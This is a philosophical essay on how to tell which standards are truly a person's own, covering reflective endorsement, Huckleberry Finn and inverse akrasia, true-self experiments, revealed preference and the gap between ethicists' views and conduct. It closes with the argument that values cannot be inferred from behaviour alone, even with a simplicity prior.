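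Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, describe Bratman as holding that a desire is a person's own when she has a policy of treating it as providing a reason. Such policies have authority because they organise her thought and action over time. If the doctor has a policy of giving titles no weight, she leaves them out when she compares jobs this year and can plan on the assumption that she will do the same next year. A passing wish to be less vain would neither keep titles out of her comparison nor let her plan on that assumption.

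A policy can also settle what judgment leaves open. Suppose the doctor thinks that research and ward work are equally worthwhile, and commits herself to the ward. Her commitment shapes her next twenty years, and it is hard to deny that it is her own, even though she has not concluded that ward work is better. Bratman accepts that something would be wrong with a person whose policies had no connection to her judgments, but he denies that this means her judgments are what make the policies her own.

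Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that he can separate having a policy of treating a desire as a reason from making the evaluative judgment that it is one. They ask whether someone could have such a policy while believing that the desire is not a reason. If she could, they suspect, the policy would not make the desire her own in any important sense. If she could not, having the policy would seem to amount to making the evaluative judgment.

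This is persuasive about a doctor who thinks titles are worthless but makes it her policy to pursue them. It is less persuasive when she thinks both options are good, because her policy then adds a commitment that was not part of her judgment. The best position probably combines the two theories, so that a person values only what she judges worthwhile, and her policies help determine how much each value counts in her life.

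### Reflecting at work and at home

These theories tend to treat a person's reflection as having one result. In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, Sebo describes someone who at work values career a little more than family, and at home values family a little more than career. He uses the example to explain how people can act against their own best judgment, and claims only that this person tends to think differently in the two places. But suppose the doctor is like this, and that in each place she considers her priorities calmly, without deceiving herself, and approves of them. Reflective endorsement then gives conflicting results about which she values more.

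Watson allows that a person may have more than one standpoint, though he is inclined to think that someone who is split severely enough has none. The doctor's split isn't severe. Frankfurt's idea of wholeheartedness gives no way to choose between her standpoints either, because she could be wholehearted about her career in the afternoon and about her family in the evening. But he says that caring about something involves wanting to go on wanting it. If she cares about both rankings in this way, each commits her to resisting the change that happens on her way home.

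The person in Sebo's example solves the practical problem by building a third point of view, which he calls "me as a person". She reasons that if she favours her job when at work and her family when at home, she values them equally overall. At home she might prefer to leave for work at ten, but she leaves at nine because that suits her as a whole. Sebo compares this overall self to a centre of gravity, which is a useful simplification but, he says, also an abstraction.

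An average of this kind depends on how she takes it. Suppose the doctor gives her career 60% of the weight at work and 40% at home. If the two settings count equally, the average is 50%. If each counts according to the time she spends there, and she works ten of her sixteen waking hours, her career gets

(10 × 60% + 6 × 40%) / 16 = 52.5%.

If she cuts her work to two hours a day, the figure falls to 42.5%, though her opinion in each place hasn't changed. She may never have held any of these averages as a view, and choosing between them requires a further judgment about what is fair.

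A more comprehensive reflection would have to be something she actually does, such as considering both sets of priorities on the train home. She might conclude that it is right to put her career first at work and her family first at home. That would be a policy in Bratman's sense, and by adopting it she would endorse both standards without making either deeper than the other. The policy would not help her decide whether to accept a promotion that took up her weekends, because that choice affects both work and home.

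She also has to reflect at a particular time and place, which may favour one side. In *The Just Soul*, Sebo (2014) imagines an early-rising poet and a hard-drinking punk musician who come to share one body, each controlling it for half the day, and later share their memories too. He argues that even after they became the day self and night self of a single person, they would still owe each other a fair compromise, although they could restrain each other more often than two friends could.

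If only the day self reflects, she can declare the night self's wishes alien, pour out the beer and regard this as self-control. Watson's appeal to a cool moment has the same weakness, because people are more likely to be cool at some hours than at others, and the test may favor the priorities they have at those hours. A drunk night self may deserve less of a say, but the doctor is as clear-headed at home with her children as she is at her desk.

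She could reduce this bias by deciding about the promotion in one place and reconsidering it in the other. If she decides on Sunday to refuse it and still accepts her reasons at the hospital on Monday morning, her decision has more authority than one she abandons when she gets there. If she changes her mind every time she moves between the two places, there may be no fact about what she would endorse on reflection apart from what she would endorse in each place.

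### When reflection has an audience

Even a verdict that she would give anywhere might flatter her. If people are a main audience for their own self-presentation, as Greenwald and Breckler argued, a person reflecting alone may still be trying to make a good impression on herself. Peeters gives the example of a student who envies a rival's higher grade and decides to identify with his own wish to congratulate the rival. Peeters suspects that the student wants to seem decent, to himself as well as to others. Velleman similarly thinks that people who identify with some of their motives may be mistaking an ideal image of themselves for who they are.

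People also face social pressure to be consistent. Sebo notes that they learn they ought to have coherent and stable preferences, which leads them to think of themselves as more unified than they are. The doctor's comprehensive verdict could be tidy mainly because she expects a sensible adult to have a tidy one.

Watson rules out such cases by requiring that the moment be free of self-deception. That makes his definition more plausible but harder to apply, because self-deceived people think they meet the requirement. The doctor cannot check by reflecting harder, since she might only produce a better performance.

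White (2023), in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, discusses Samantha, who has resolved to stop apologising when she isn't wrong but sometimes still does it to keep the peace. She could say "That's not who I really am", but someone in denial could say the same thing to avoid having to change. White points out that the words can express either an aspiration or a denial. What Samantha does afterwards is more informative. If she is disappointed when she apologises needlessly and tries to stand her ground next time, her judgement of herself is influencing how she acts.

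A performance can be hard to tell from an aspiration at first, and it may become one. A doctor may begin by telling herself a flattering story about her devotion to patients, then give up a title because she has come to believe the story. Her commitment is not false merely because the story began as flattery.

### Standards that a person disowns

Reflective endorsement distinguishes the hidden standards an agent values from those that only affect her. If the doctor conceals her ambition from her colleagues but approves of it whenever she thinks about it, she values prestige and only professes modesty, so a standard can have authority even when it is hidden. If she gave up her parents' ranking of people by title but still feels smaller beside a professor, the ranking affects her even though she does not value it. White's account suggests that this can happen because people who try to leave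 an identity behind may go on seeing situations the way they learned to when they held it.

An unacknowledged standard is harder to judge because she has never considered it for what it is. The test is what she would say if she recognised its influence and thought about it honestly. She might disown it, or she might be relieved to admit that she is ambitious. Until she recognises it, nobody, including the doctor, can be sure which she would do.

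A standard she disowns can therefore affect what she does without being one of her values. This is the theory's most useful result, because it lets an observer accept strong evidence that prestige influences her without concluding that her professed values are a sham.

The drawback of this test is that people can disown what is plainly a large part of them. Sayre-McCord and Smith describe an alcoholic who sincerely wishes that her desire to get drunk had no effect on her. That desire may still be so central to who she is that she could not honestly deny it. They accept that theories like Frankfurt's may describe what a person willingly owns, but they think that anything stable enough to be characteristic of her is also recognisably her own. Paphitis (2010), in *Control and Authenticity*, goes further and argues that people who exclude such traits from their true selves are deceived about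 themselves.

Disowning a standard may also excuse too much. Frankfurt says that people who renounce a tendency and struggle conscientiously against it are no longer responsible for its persistence or for the conduct it leads to. Suppose the doctor does this, but on a hiring committee she still ranks a candidate lower because he has no title, and he doesn't get the job. She may not value titles, but she still judged him by his lack of one.

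The theory also treats a person's considered judgment as settling what they value, even when that judgment is worse than the impulse it rejects. In inverse akrasia, someone does the right thing despite judging it to be wrong, and the theory implies that this good act did not express what the person valued.

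## Values shown in conduct against the agent's own judgment

The most famous case of inverse akrasia comes from Mark Twain's 1884 novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy of 13 or 14, has run away from his violent father. Jim has run away from Miss Watson, who owns him as a slave, after overhearing that she meant to sell him down the river. The two are drifting down the Mississippi on a raft, and Jim expects to be free once they reach Cairo, Illinois. As they get close, Jim tells Huck that he will save up to buy his wife and children, and that if their owner refuses to sell the children, he will get someone to steal them.

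This horrifies Huck. He grew up in Missouri among people who think of slaves as property, and his conscience troubles him for helping to rob Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. When he decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, he feels "light as a feather". But as he sets off, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he ever had. Two armed men looking for runaways then stop Huck and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He keeps the men away by making them think his father is on the raft with smallpox. Then he goes back to Jim, sure that he has done wrong.

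Most readers think better of Huck than Harry Frankfurt's and Gary Watson's views seem to imply. Both thought, in different ways, that people value only what they would endorse on reflection. If so, Huck seems to have valued Miss Watson's property above Jim's freedom and saved his friend out of weakness of will.

### A feeling or a reason

The episode became a standard example in philosophy after *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) described it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck's conscience produces arguments about Miss Watson and about the stranger who owns Jim's children. When Jim calls him a friend, Huck feels sick and paddles more slowly, without weighing the claims of friendship.

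On this reading Huck has only one standard, the one he learned in Missouri, and he acts on a feeling that conflicts with it. Bennett thinks people should use such feelings to check their principles, but should not always act on the feelings. For example, a mother may rightly hand her screaming child to a doctor, however much she pities the child. Huck's mistake, in Bennett's view, is that he never considers revising his morality. Back on the raft, he gives up on morality altogether and decides to do whatever comes handiest.

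If Huck acted on a mere feeling, it is hard to see why he deserves much credit. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, think he deserves it because he acted for a good moral reason without knowing it. In her later work, Nomy Arpaly explains that Huck keeps noticing things about Jim that are evidence that Jim is a person like himself, but never draws the conclusion. If so, Huck has a standard hidden from himself that is better than the one he professes.

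James Montmarquet objected that Huck deserves no praise, because he had no moral belief that he should help Jim and so could not have acted on one. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that objection and treats Huck as typical of many everyday moral responses. This is plausible for ordinary kindness, since someone can catch a stranger's falling child without first believing that she ought to.

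### Whether Huck thought he was doing wrong

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck was acting against his judgment. About ten years after finishing the novel, Twain added some lines to this scene for a reading tour. In the new version, Huck says as he paddles away that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If he had no settled judgment by then, he couldn't have acted against one. Twain introduced the reading as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience".

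In another passage, Huck tells his conscience that it would have kept him awake for a week whether or not he betrayed Jim. Holton infers that Huck's conscience checks what he does against every moral code he has absorbed, even when the codes conflict. It could have reproached him for betraying Jim only if he already recognised, to some extent, that doing so was wrong. On this reading, Huck has two standards and is partly aware of both.

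The published novel supports this less clearly. Huck is unsure only whether he is glad he set out, and afterwards he says he "knowed very well" that he had done wrong. Holton suggests that Huck means wrong according to his conscience. That is possible, but a reader who hasn't seen the later additions could reasonably take Huck at his word.

Holton also has a more general reason for doubt. People like to think well of themselves, so they have an incentive to overlook their bad motives but not their good ones. If concern for Jim as a person was guiding Huck, he should have been glad to notice it. Holton calls the supposed condition moral blindsight, after blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they can't see. He accepts that people can do something skilfully without knowing that they are doing it. Cyclists, for example, start a turn by briefly steering the opposite way, and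 most don't know it. But that happens too fast to notice, whereas Huck notices each of his decisions and worries about it.

This argument doesn't rule out inverse akrasia, which Holton thinks is common. One example is a person who does the right thing out of fear, against a mistaken judgment. But he thinks people rarely do the right thing for a moral reason while having no idea that the reason is a moral one.

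*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) examines Huck's behavior in the last part of the novel, when Jim is a prisoner on a plantation. At first Huck still seems to care about Jim, because he tears up a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is and accepts that he may go to hell for it. But then he lets Tom Sawyer turn the rescue into a weeks-long game. The boys fill Jim's cabin with rats and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well the trick worked. Clarke concludes that Huck probably never saw Jim as a person in the sense that Arpaly's argument requires.

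Even on the raft, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children, not for the children themselves. But the novel's final chapters are poor evidence of Huck's psychology, since literary scholars often read them as an allegory of American race relations after the Civil War.

Arpaly replies to such criticism that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly. She also gives a plausible invented example, a young fan of the novelist Ayn Rand who preaches that selfishness is a virtue but is habitually generous. Still, philosophers who cite readers' admiration for Huck as evidence need to know what those readers admire, and that depends on what is in the book.

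Bennett's companion example shows how easily an observer can wrongly attribute a hidden conscience to someone. Bennett thought that Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, had kept his human sympathies while acting against them, and that this conflict caused his stomach convulsions. Holton replies that Himmler had described such pains to his fiancée in 1928, long before the murders. In the speech Bennett quotes, Himmler also said that decency was owed only to people "of our own blood". The pains, though real, are therefore not evidence that he still held a better standard than the one he professed.

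### How much of the person a motive involves

Arpaly and Schroeder propose that praise and blame depend on the whole self, whereas many philosophers identify the real self with one part of the person, such as reflective reason. A person deserves more credit for a good act, or more blame for a bad one, the better its motives are integrated with the rest of her personality. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. Her considered judgment about what to do is one part of her among others and does not override the rest.

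Arpaly thinks that Huck's racism is shallow and his concern for Jim deep. If Clarke's reading is better, that concern was less deep than she supposes and Huck deserves less credit, but this would not refute the theory.

Suppose a consultant whom the doctor admires persuades her that good doctors keep their distance, and she resolves to go home when her shift ends. That evening a frightened patient asks her to stay. She stays for an hour and calls herself soft on the way home. By the test of reflective endorsement, she gave in to a feeling she disowns. But suppose she also phones patients' families on her days off and lies awake over difficult cases. Her concern is then deep and fits most of what she does, while the principle she broke is new. On the whole-self view, she deserves credit for staying, even though she would refuse it.

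The view can be harsher about her ambition, because disowning it doesn't make it shallow. It is shallow if she wants a title only when the annual ballot comes round and the wish conflicts with nearly everything else she cares about. But if it determines whose opinions she listens to, which invitations she accepts and how she feels on her birthday, it is deep whatever she thinks of it, and her modesty may be shallow.

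On the whole-self view, therefore, authority has little special weight, and depth depends mainly on something like persistence and breadth. The view works well for people who disown what is plainly a large part of them, but less well for people who are deeply divided. If the doctor cares deeply about both prestige and patients, each motive conflicts with another deep one, so neither is fully integrated. She would then get less credit for staying with the patient than a colleague who had never cared about prestige, although staying may have been harder for her.

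### Wrongdoing that is out of character

Other philosophers keep the idea of a real self but define it without reference to reflection. Chandra Sripada identifies it with what a person cares about. In his sense, to care about something is to want it for its own sake, to be committed to continuing to want it, to tend to judge it good, and to respond emotionally to how it fares. People can be wrong about what they care about. Sripada holds that they are morally responsible for an action only if it expresses at least one of their cares.

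Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, responds with the reverse of Huck's case. Enkrasia is acting on one's own judgment. In inverse enkrasia, a person does wrong by following a mistaken judgment that goes against what she really cares about. In the example, Huck overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over. By hypothesis he cares about Jim and doesn't care about slavery, so the betrayal expresses none of his cares, and Sripada's theory implies that he isn't responsible for it. Yet he seems clearly to blame. Arpaly's young Rand fan also seems clearly to blame if, for once, she musters the willpower to be selfish and scornfully refuses to help a charity.

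A defender of the real self could reply that this Huck must care about slavery at least a little, or he would not have acted as he did. Rudy-Hiller borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. For example, a person who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to her and that she has followed them out of habit. Saying that Huck cares about property rights does not help either, because one can find a care behind almost any action that way. Even Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whom Sripada considers a clear case of someone not expressing himself, could count as caring about pleasure.

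Rudy-Hiller concludes that people can be responsible for conduct that doesn't express who they really are. He counts Arpaly and Schroeder among his opponents, but his argument is weaker against their whole-self view, because that view allows degrees of blame. They could say that Huck is to blame for betraying Jim, but less so than a slave hunter who believes in his work and enjoys it.

If Rudy-Hiller is right, observers can't infer a deep standard from blame. If the doctor had walked away from the frightened patient, her colleagues might have blamed her without needing to conclude that she doesn't care about patients. The kosher example shows that a standard can guide someone's behaviour for decades even if she cares very little about it, so breadth alone does not prove that it matters to her.

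Neil Levy, by contrast, thinks that actions deeply reflect people's real selves "only when consciousness has played a causal role" in producing them. Hartford's *Complex Akrasia and Blameworthiness* quotes his argument that conscious thought lets otherwise rather isolated parts of the brain communicate. When people deliberate consciously, all of their attitudes, including unconscious ones, can therefore contribute to the decision. Such a decision reflects the entire person, whereas an impulse may come from only one part.

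Levy and Arpaly both ask what expresses the whole person, but Levy's argument favors Huck's decision to report Jim, because Huck reached it by deliberating. The argument is weak because an attitude that could contribute to deliberation may not actually do so. Bennett observed that Huck's affection for Jim did not appear in his reasoning. Huck had learned many arguments about property but none about the rights of slaves, so he could argue only one side. How well conscious deliberation represents a person may depend on whether she can put what matters to her into words.

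Hartford questions a related idea of Levy's, that people are to blame only for what they knowingly do wrong, or for what results from it. Suppose a person who is morally ahead of her time does something she considers wrong, while others do the same without a second thought. Hartford argues that she is no more to blame than they are, and perhaps less, because knowing that she is doing wrong can show a concern they lack. When the doctor winces as she ticks the box for the titled post, her choice is likewise evidence of one standard and her wince is evidence of another.

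### In between having a belief and lacking it

All these arguments assume that a divided person has two definite attitudes, and concern which is more her own. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, thinks that she may not fully have either. His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of each term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good point than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this and try to correct it. Schwitzgebel uses the case to ask whether she believes that the races are intellectually equal.

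Schwitzgebel answers that neither yes nor no is quite right. He thinks that to believe something is to have a cluster of tendencies to act, feel and reason in certain ways. Someone who believes that the ice is thin says so, skates warily, warns others and imagines accidents. People can have some of the relevant tendencies and not others. He compares Juliet to a computer that is stable except after it has run a print job. Anyone describing the computer accurately would say when it crashes rather than insist that it is or isn't stable.

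He defends this answer by finding fault with four others.

| What Juliet believes | Supporters | Schwitzgebel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| What she sincerely judges: the races are equal | Aaron Zimmerman, Tamar Gendler | It leaves out how she treats people, and habits respond to evidence too |
| What her conduct suggests: they are not equal | David Hunter | It leaves out what she concludes whenever she thinks about it |
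| One in a debate, the other in class | Darrell Rowbottom | It can't tell us what she believes while mowing the lawn, and she can react both ways at once |
| Both | Brie Gertler | It adds only confusion to a description of how she acts and when |

His last argument is practical. If sincerely judging something to be true were enough to believe it, people could congratulate themselves on having the right beliefs without changing how they live. He uses himself as an example. He says he values family over work, but he leaves for work early, comes home late, and feels more elated by his rising prestige than by his son's successes at school. When his wife asks whether he really believes family matters more, he thinks the best answer is "kind of".

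That answer may annoy his wife, but it is more accurate than either alternative, and it would fit the doctor too. Schwitzgebel says that it takes work to bring one's habits into line with an important judgment, and the doctor can make her professed standard more fully her own by living up to it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, object that Schwitzgebel describes Juliet's behaviour without explaining it. In their view, beliefs are representations stored in separate fragments of the mind, which would explain how people can hold contradictory beliefs that they never put together. They argue that Juliet has an egalitarian belief that she uses in speech and planning, and a racist one that guides her quick reactions. She fully holds both, but different processes have access to each.

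They argue that stored representations explain more than tendencies do. A glass doesn't break because of its fragility alone; something has to hit it. In their view, a tendency likewise can't cause behaviour without a mental event, such as the activation of a representation. How people represent a task also affects how well they do it. People sort cards faster and with fewer mistakes when asked for the spades and clubs than when asked for the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions pick out the same cards.

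Their third reason comes from a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. After participants had turned knobs, a task they found boring, the experimenters paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while $1 was not. The badly paid participants therefore faced a conflict between having lied for almost nothing and believing they were good people, and they resolved it by coming to believe the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that explaining this result requires beliefs that can conflict with one another and cause changes.

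These are good reasons to think that mental representations help to cause behaviour, but weaker reasons to think that Juliet stores a general belief that black people are less intelligent. Hundreds of particular memories and associations could bias her in the same way without amounting to that belief. The most direct experiments on evaluations that people had given up also found no sign that the old evaluations were still stored.

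The two theories differ about whether contradictory attitudes can coexist. According to Schwitzgebel, nobody can fully believe both something and its opposite, because the tendencies that make up one belief conflict with those that make up the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think people can, as long as the two beliefs are in separate fragments.

The disagreement is narrower for standards. The doctor can judge herself both by her title and by how her patients do. She may favor different posts depending on which standard she uses, but the two don't contradict each other, so on either theory she could fully hold both. The theories disagree only if she holds prestige as a standard and also rejects it. Schwitzgebel would say that she partly holds it, and that once we know when it affects her, there is nothing more to find out. On the other theory, there is a further fact about whether she has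 the standard stored, and it could stay stored for years without being used.

### Whose values decide where the true self lies

The argument from Huck starts from the impression that his kindness is more truly his own than the lessons he learned in Missouri. Experiments suggest that observers may have this impression because they approve of kindness.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran the experiments that Lee and Feldman repeated. In the first, 130 participants read about changes in a person that were morally good, morally bad or neutral (such as switching to a different kind of computer). They chose whether each change came from the person's "true self" (the deepest, most essential part of them), their "surface self" (what they had learned from society or other people), or neither. The researchers reversed the direction of the moral changes for some participants, so that the same story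 could end well or badly.

Participants favoured good changes, and the kind of change accounted for about 39% of the relevant variation in their choices. In the replication it accounted for 20%, which is still substantial. To test the effect of observers' own politics, Newman and colleagues presented another 201 people with changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently, such as from atheist to religious or from sexist to egalitarian.

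People seem to have a less clear idea of where bad changes come from. When participants in the replication rated the surface self separately on a 0–100 scale, good and bad changes averaged almost the same, 47.4 and 47.6, according to the researchers' *Reply to decision letter #372*.

Another experiment used a conflict much like Huck's. Participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to say that his desire belonged to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to say that his belief did. Both groups read about the same man, so the difference must have come from the participants.

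In 2018 Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia all tended to see the true self as morally good. Even misanthropes, who think badly of people in general, shared the belief. Lee and Feldman also cite a 2020 study that found the tendency across age groups. But *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits*, which reports four studies with 2,911 participants, found that people don't always think a life of moral excellence brings someone closest to their true self.

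Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that philosophers' favourite examples have misled them. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people say the craving isn't part of her true self. If Sandra instead feels an aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it because her friends all use the drug, people tend to see the aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it just as firmly. Their judgments depend on heroin being bad, and which desire she disowns makes little difference.

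Huck's case can also be reversed. Suppose a boy's abolitionist parents have taught him that slavery is evil. He sincerely agrees and resolves to hide a runaway, but when slave hunters question him, an old contempt for black people overcomes him and he reveals the hiding place. Many readers would probably say that the boy who hated slavery was the real one and that something else had taken over. If so, they don't think that conduct generally reveals more than judgment does. In both cases they identify the boy with the motive they admire, which appears in Huck's conduct and in the other boy's judgment.

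This seriously weakens Huck's story as evidence that unendorsed motives express the real self, and it weakens the addict as evidence for reflective endorsement just as much. It should also make us cautious about one of Sripada's examples, a man with a puritanical upbringing who judges that sexual pleasure is forbidden but, Sripada stipulates, doesn't really care about sexual propriety. Many philosophers will readily accept that, but a conservative reader might find it easier to believe that the man really cares about chastity and that his sexual desires are foreign to him.

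Even if people are right that everyone's true self is good, identifying it would show what is good, not what a particular person values. Liberals and conservatives disagree about where the true self lies, and they can't both be right, so an observer would have to settle their moral disagreement before learning anything about the person.

A better reply for Arpaly and Schroeder is that their theory is about praise and blame, which should depend partly on whether an act was good. They need a separate argument that Huck's concern for Jim is deep, but they can base it on how long the concern lasts and how much of his behaviour it affects, without approving of the concern. They must then apply the same test to the boy who points to the barn. If contempt for black people has shaped his conduct for years, it is a deep part of him, even if we prefer his principles.

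Knobe's third case gives this reply some support. Sandra now feels drawn to one university subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she ought to study another. Neither subject is morally better. Knobe says that most people see the subject she is drawn to as closer to her true self, although he gives no figures. People may trust urges more than reflection when nothing moral is at stake. But Knobe mentions that Sandra stays up at night reading about that subject and writes about it in her journal, so people may be responding to how persistent her interest is and how much of her life it takes up. An experimenter could test this with a version of the story in which Sandra spends equal time on both subjects in the evenings.

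The doctor's colleagues could guard against the same bias when they judge how deep her ambition goes. One of them could list what she has done over several years, replace every mention of titles with X and every mention of patients with Y, and give the list to someone who doesn't know her. If that person thinks X matters more to her, a colleague who admires her devotion to patients should take that judgment seriously.

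## Inferring values from words and behaviour

A stranger who reads the list of the doctor's actions, with titles labelled X and patients labelled Y, may see at once that she keeps choosing X. It is harder to tell whether she values X, especially if she insists that she doesn't. In such conflicts, economists have traditionally ignored what people say and inferred their preferences from what they choose among the things they can afford. This approach, which Paul Samuelson developed in 1938, is called revealed preference.

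Simple choices, such as a child picking chocolate ice cream over vanilla, are good evidence of what a person prefers. But choices also reflect impulse, inattention and false beliefs, so *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative ones, which represent a person's actual interests. At four companies, between 25% and 43% of employees were in the retirement savings plan six months after they were hired if they had to sign up for it, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. Employees were free to choose under both systems, so an economist who relied on their choices alone would conclude that most of them wanted to save only when they were enrolled automatically.

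Habit and constraint also make it hard to infer values from behaviour. A man who takes the bus to work every day may like the bus, be unable to afford a car, or be acting out of habit.

Timing can also make one person's choices conflict. Beshears and colleagues describe someone who counts anything in the future at half its value. She is considering an effort that costs 4 and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. When both are still in the future, the effort looks worthwhile:

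½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1.

When the time comes to make the effort, its cost counts in full:

½ × 6 − 4 = −1.

A person may plan to do something and then not do it. Both the plan and the failure to act reveal a preference, so an observer who treats the plan as what she really wants needs a reason beyond her choices.

A person's words might help show what she values. In an American survey, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year before starting again. Those attempts are also behaviour, and they support what the smokers said, but anyone who looked only at cigarette purchases would miss them. Behaviour gave less support to what employees said at one company, where two-thirds of those surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of these employees planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues conclude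 that economists shouldn't take self-reports at face value but should give them some weight.

### What ethicists say and do

Ethicists think about right and wrong for a living, so their conduct ought to match their stated standards more closely than other people's does. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked the professors to rate how good or bad various actions were on a nine-point scale, and then to report their own behaviour. They also checked some answers against voting records and a membership list, and sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students.

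| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Rated giving 10% of one's income to charity as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income that donors said they gave in 2008 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Rated not consistently answering students' emails as bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
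| Average number of replies to the three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists held more demanding views about meat and charity, but they did not behave better overall. Across all measures, the correlation between how strongly professors held a view and how well they lived up to it was weak, at 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for non-philosophers.

The professors' reports of their own conduct were not very reliable either. Of the 122 who received all three test messages and said they answered every student email, only 31% answered all three. Some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean one whose name they recognised. Among those who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening. Even if that meal was always in the evening, the figure should have been about one in seven, or 14%.

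All three groups voted equally often, but ethicists who rated voting highly voted more than ethicists who didn't (a correlation of 0.36), while there was no such relationship among professors outside philosophy (0.01). If ethicists' principles had led them to vote, they should have voted more often than the other groups on average, or at least varied more in how often they voted. Schwitzgebel and Rust think the simplest explanation is that ethicists had adjusted their principles to fit their habits. A match between people's words and conduct is therefore weak evidence that their principles shaped their conduct.

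The study has important limits. Only 58% of the professors replied, much of the conduct is self-reported, and ethicists may have differed from their colleagues before they studied ethics. The professors also rated how good or bad an action was, not whether they felt obliged to do or avoid it, so someone who thinks eating beef is slightly bad can eat it without abandoning a standard. None of the 12 people who gave meat the worst possible rating had eaten it at their last evening meal.

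A gap between a person's stated norm and their conduct does not reveal a second norm. If an ethicist who condemns eating meat eats a hamburger, this does not show that he secretly judges himself by how much beef he eats. He may be weak-willed, he may care less about animals than he says, or he may have been a guest and eaten what his host served.

### Why any values fit any behaviour

Even if the doctor's colleagues could watch everything she did, they could not work out what she values from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The result comes from research on machines that learn what people want by watching them, but it applies equally to human observers.

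The proof uses three terms. A policy, written π, specifies what a person would do in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1 according to how much the person values it. A planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness. An observer who knows π has to find a planner and a reward function that fit together to produce it, so that

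p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner satisfies this equation, namely the one that produces π no matter what R is. Further observation can't help, because this argument already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are also part of π.

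The difficulty remains with planners more realistic than that absurd one. The doctor gives up the titled post at the open meeting and asks for it on the secret ballot. Three accounts of her fit both choices. In the table, giving up the title is worth 0, and the other numbers are invented.

| Account | Worth of taking the title at the meeting | Worth of taking it on the ballot | How she plans | Her mistake |
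|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak modesty: she values modesty but gives in when alone | −0.4 | −0.4 | Well in company, badly alone | The ballot |
| Skilled ambition: she values prestige (0.4) and a modest reputation (0.8) | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | 0.4 | Well everywhere | None |
| Fearful ambition: she values prestige but disclaims it from a misplaced fear | 0.4 | 0.4 | Badly in company, well alone | The meeting |

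The fear in the last row might be a childhood dread of seeming greedy, unrelated to anything she now cares about. A friend who wanted to help her would need to know which account was right. If she has weak modesty, the friend should help her resist the ballot. If she has fearful ambition, the friend should encourage her to speak up at the meeting. If she is skilfully ambitious, she needs no help.

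The essay *humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a similar example, in which someone's behaviour changes whenever an event X occurs. We would naturally say that X overrides the person's values if it is coercive brain surgery, but lets them act on those values if it is a release from annoying social obligations. The behaviour is the same in both cases. Secrecy could affect the doctor in either way, and her colleagues can't tell which from the ballot paper.

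Her colleagues could test her in new situations, but defenders of each account can adjust it to fit the results. Suppose her colleagues suspect that she asked for the title only because she was tired, and she asks for it again after a week's holiday. A defender of weak modesty can reply that being alone weakens her, whether or not she is tired. Her colleagues might lose patience with an account that needs a new excuse for every result, and prefer the simplest account.

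### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits a policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.

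But an observer who has the policy can turn it into a pair, a set of values and a rule for choosing actions, with almost no extra code. Two such pairs are about as simple as any can be, but they are useless. In one, the doctor values nothing and simply does what she does. In the other, whatever she does scores 1, everything else scores 0, and she always takes the action with the highest score. She then values giving up titles at meetings and taking them on ballots, and has never made a mistake.

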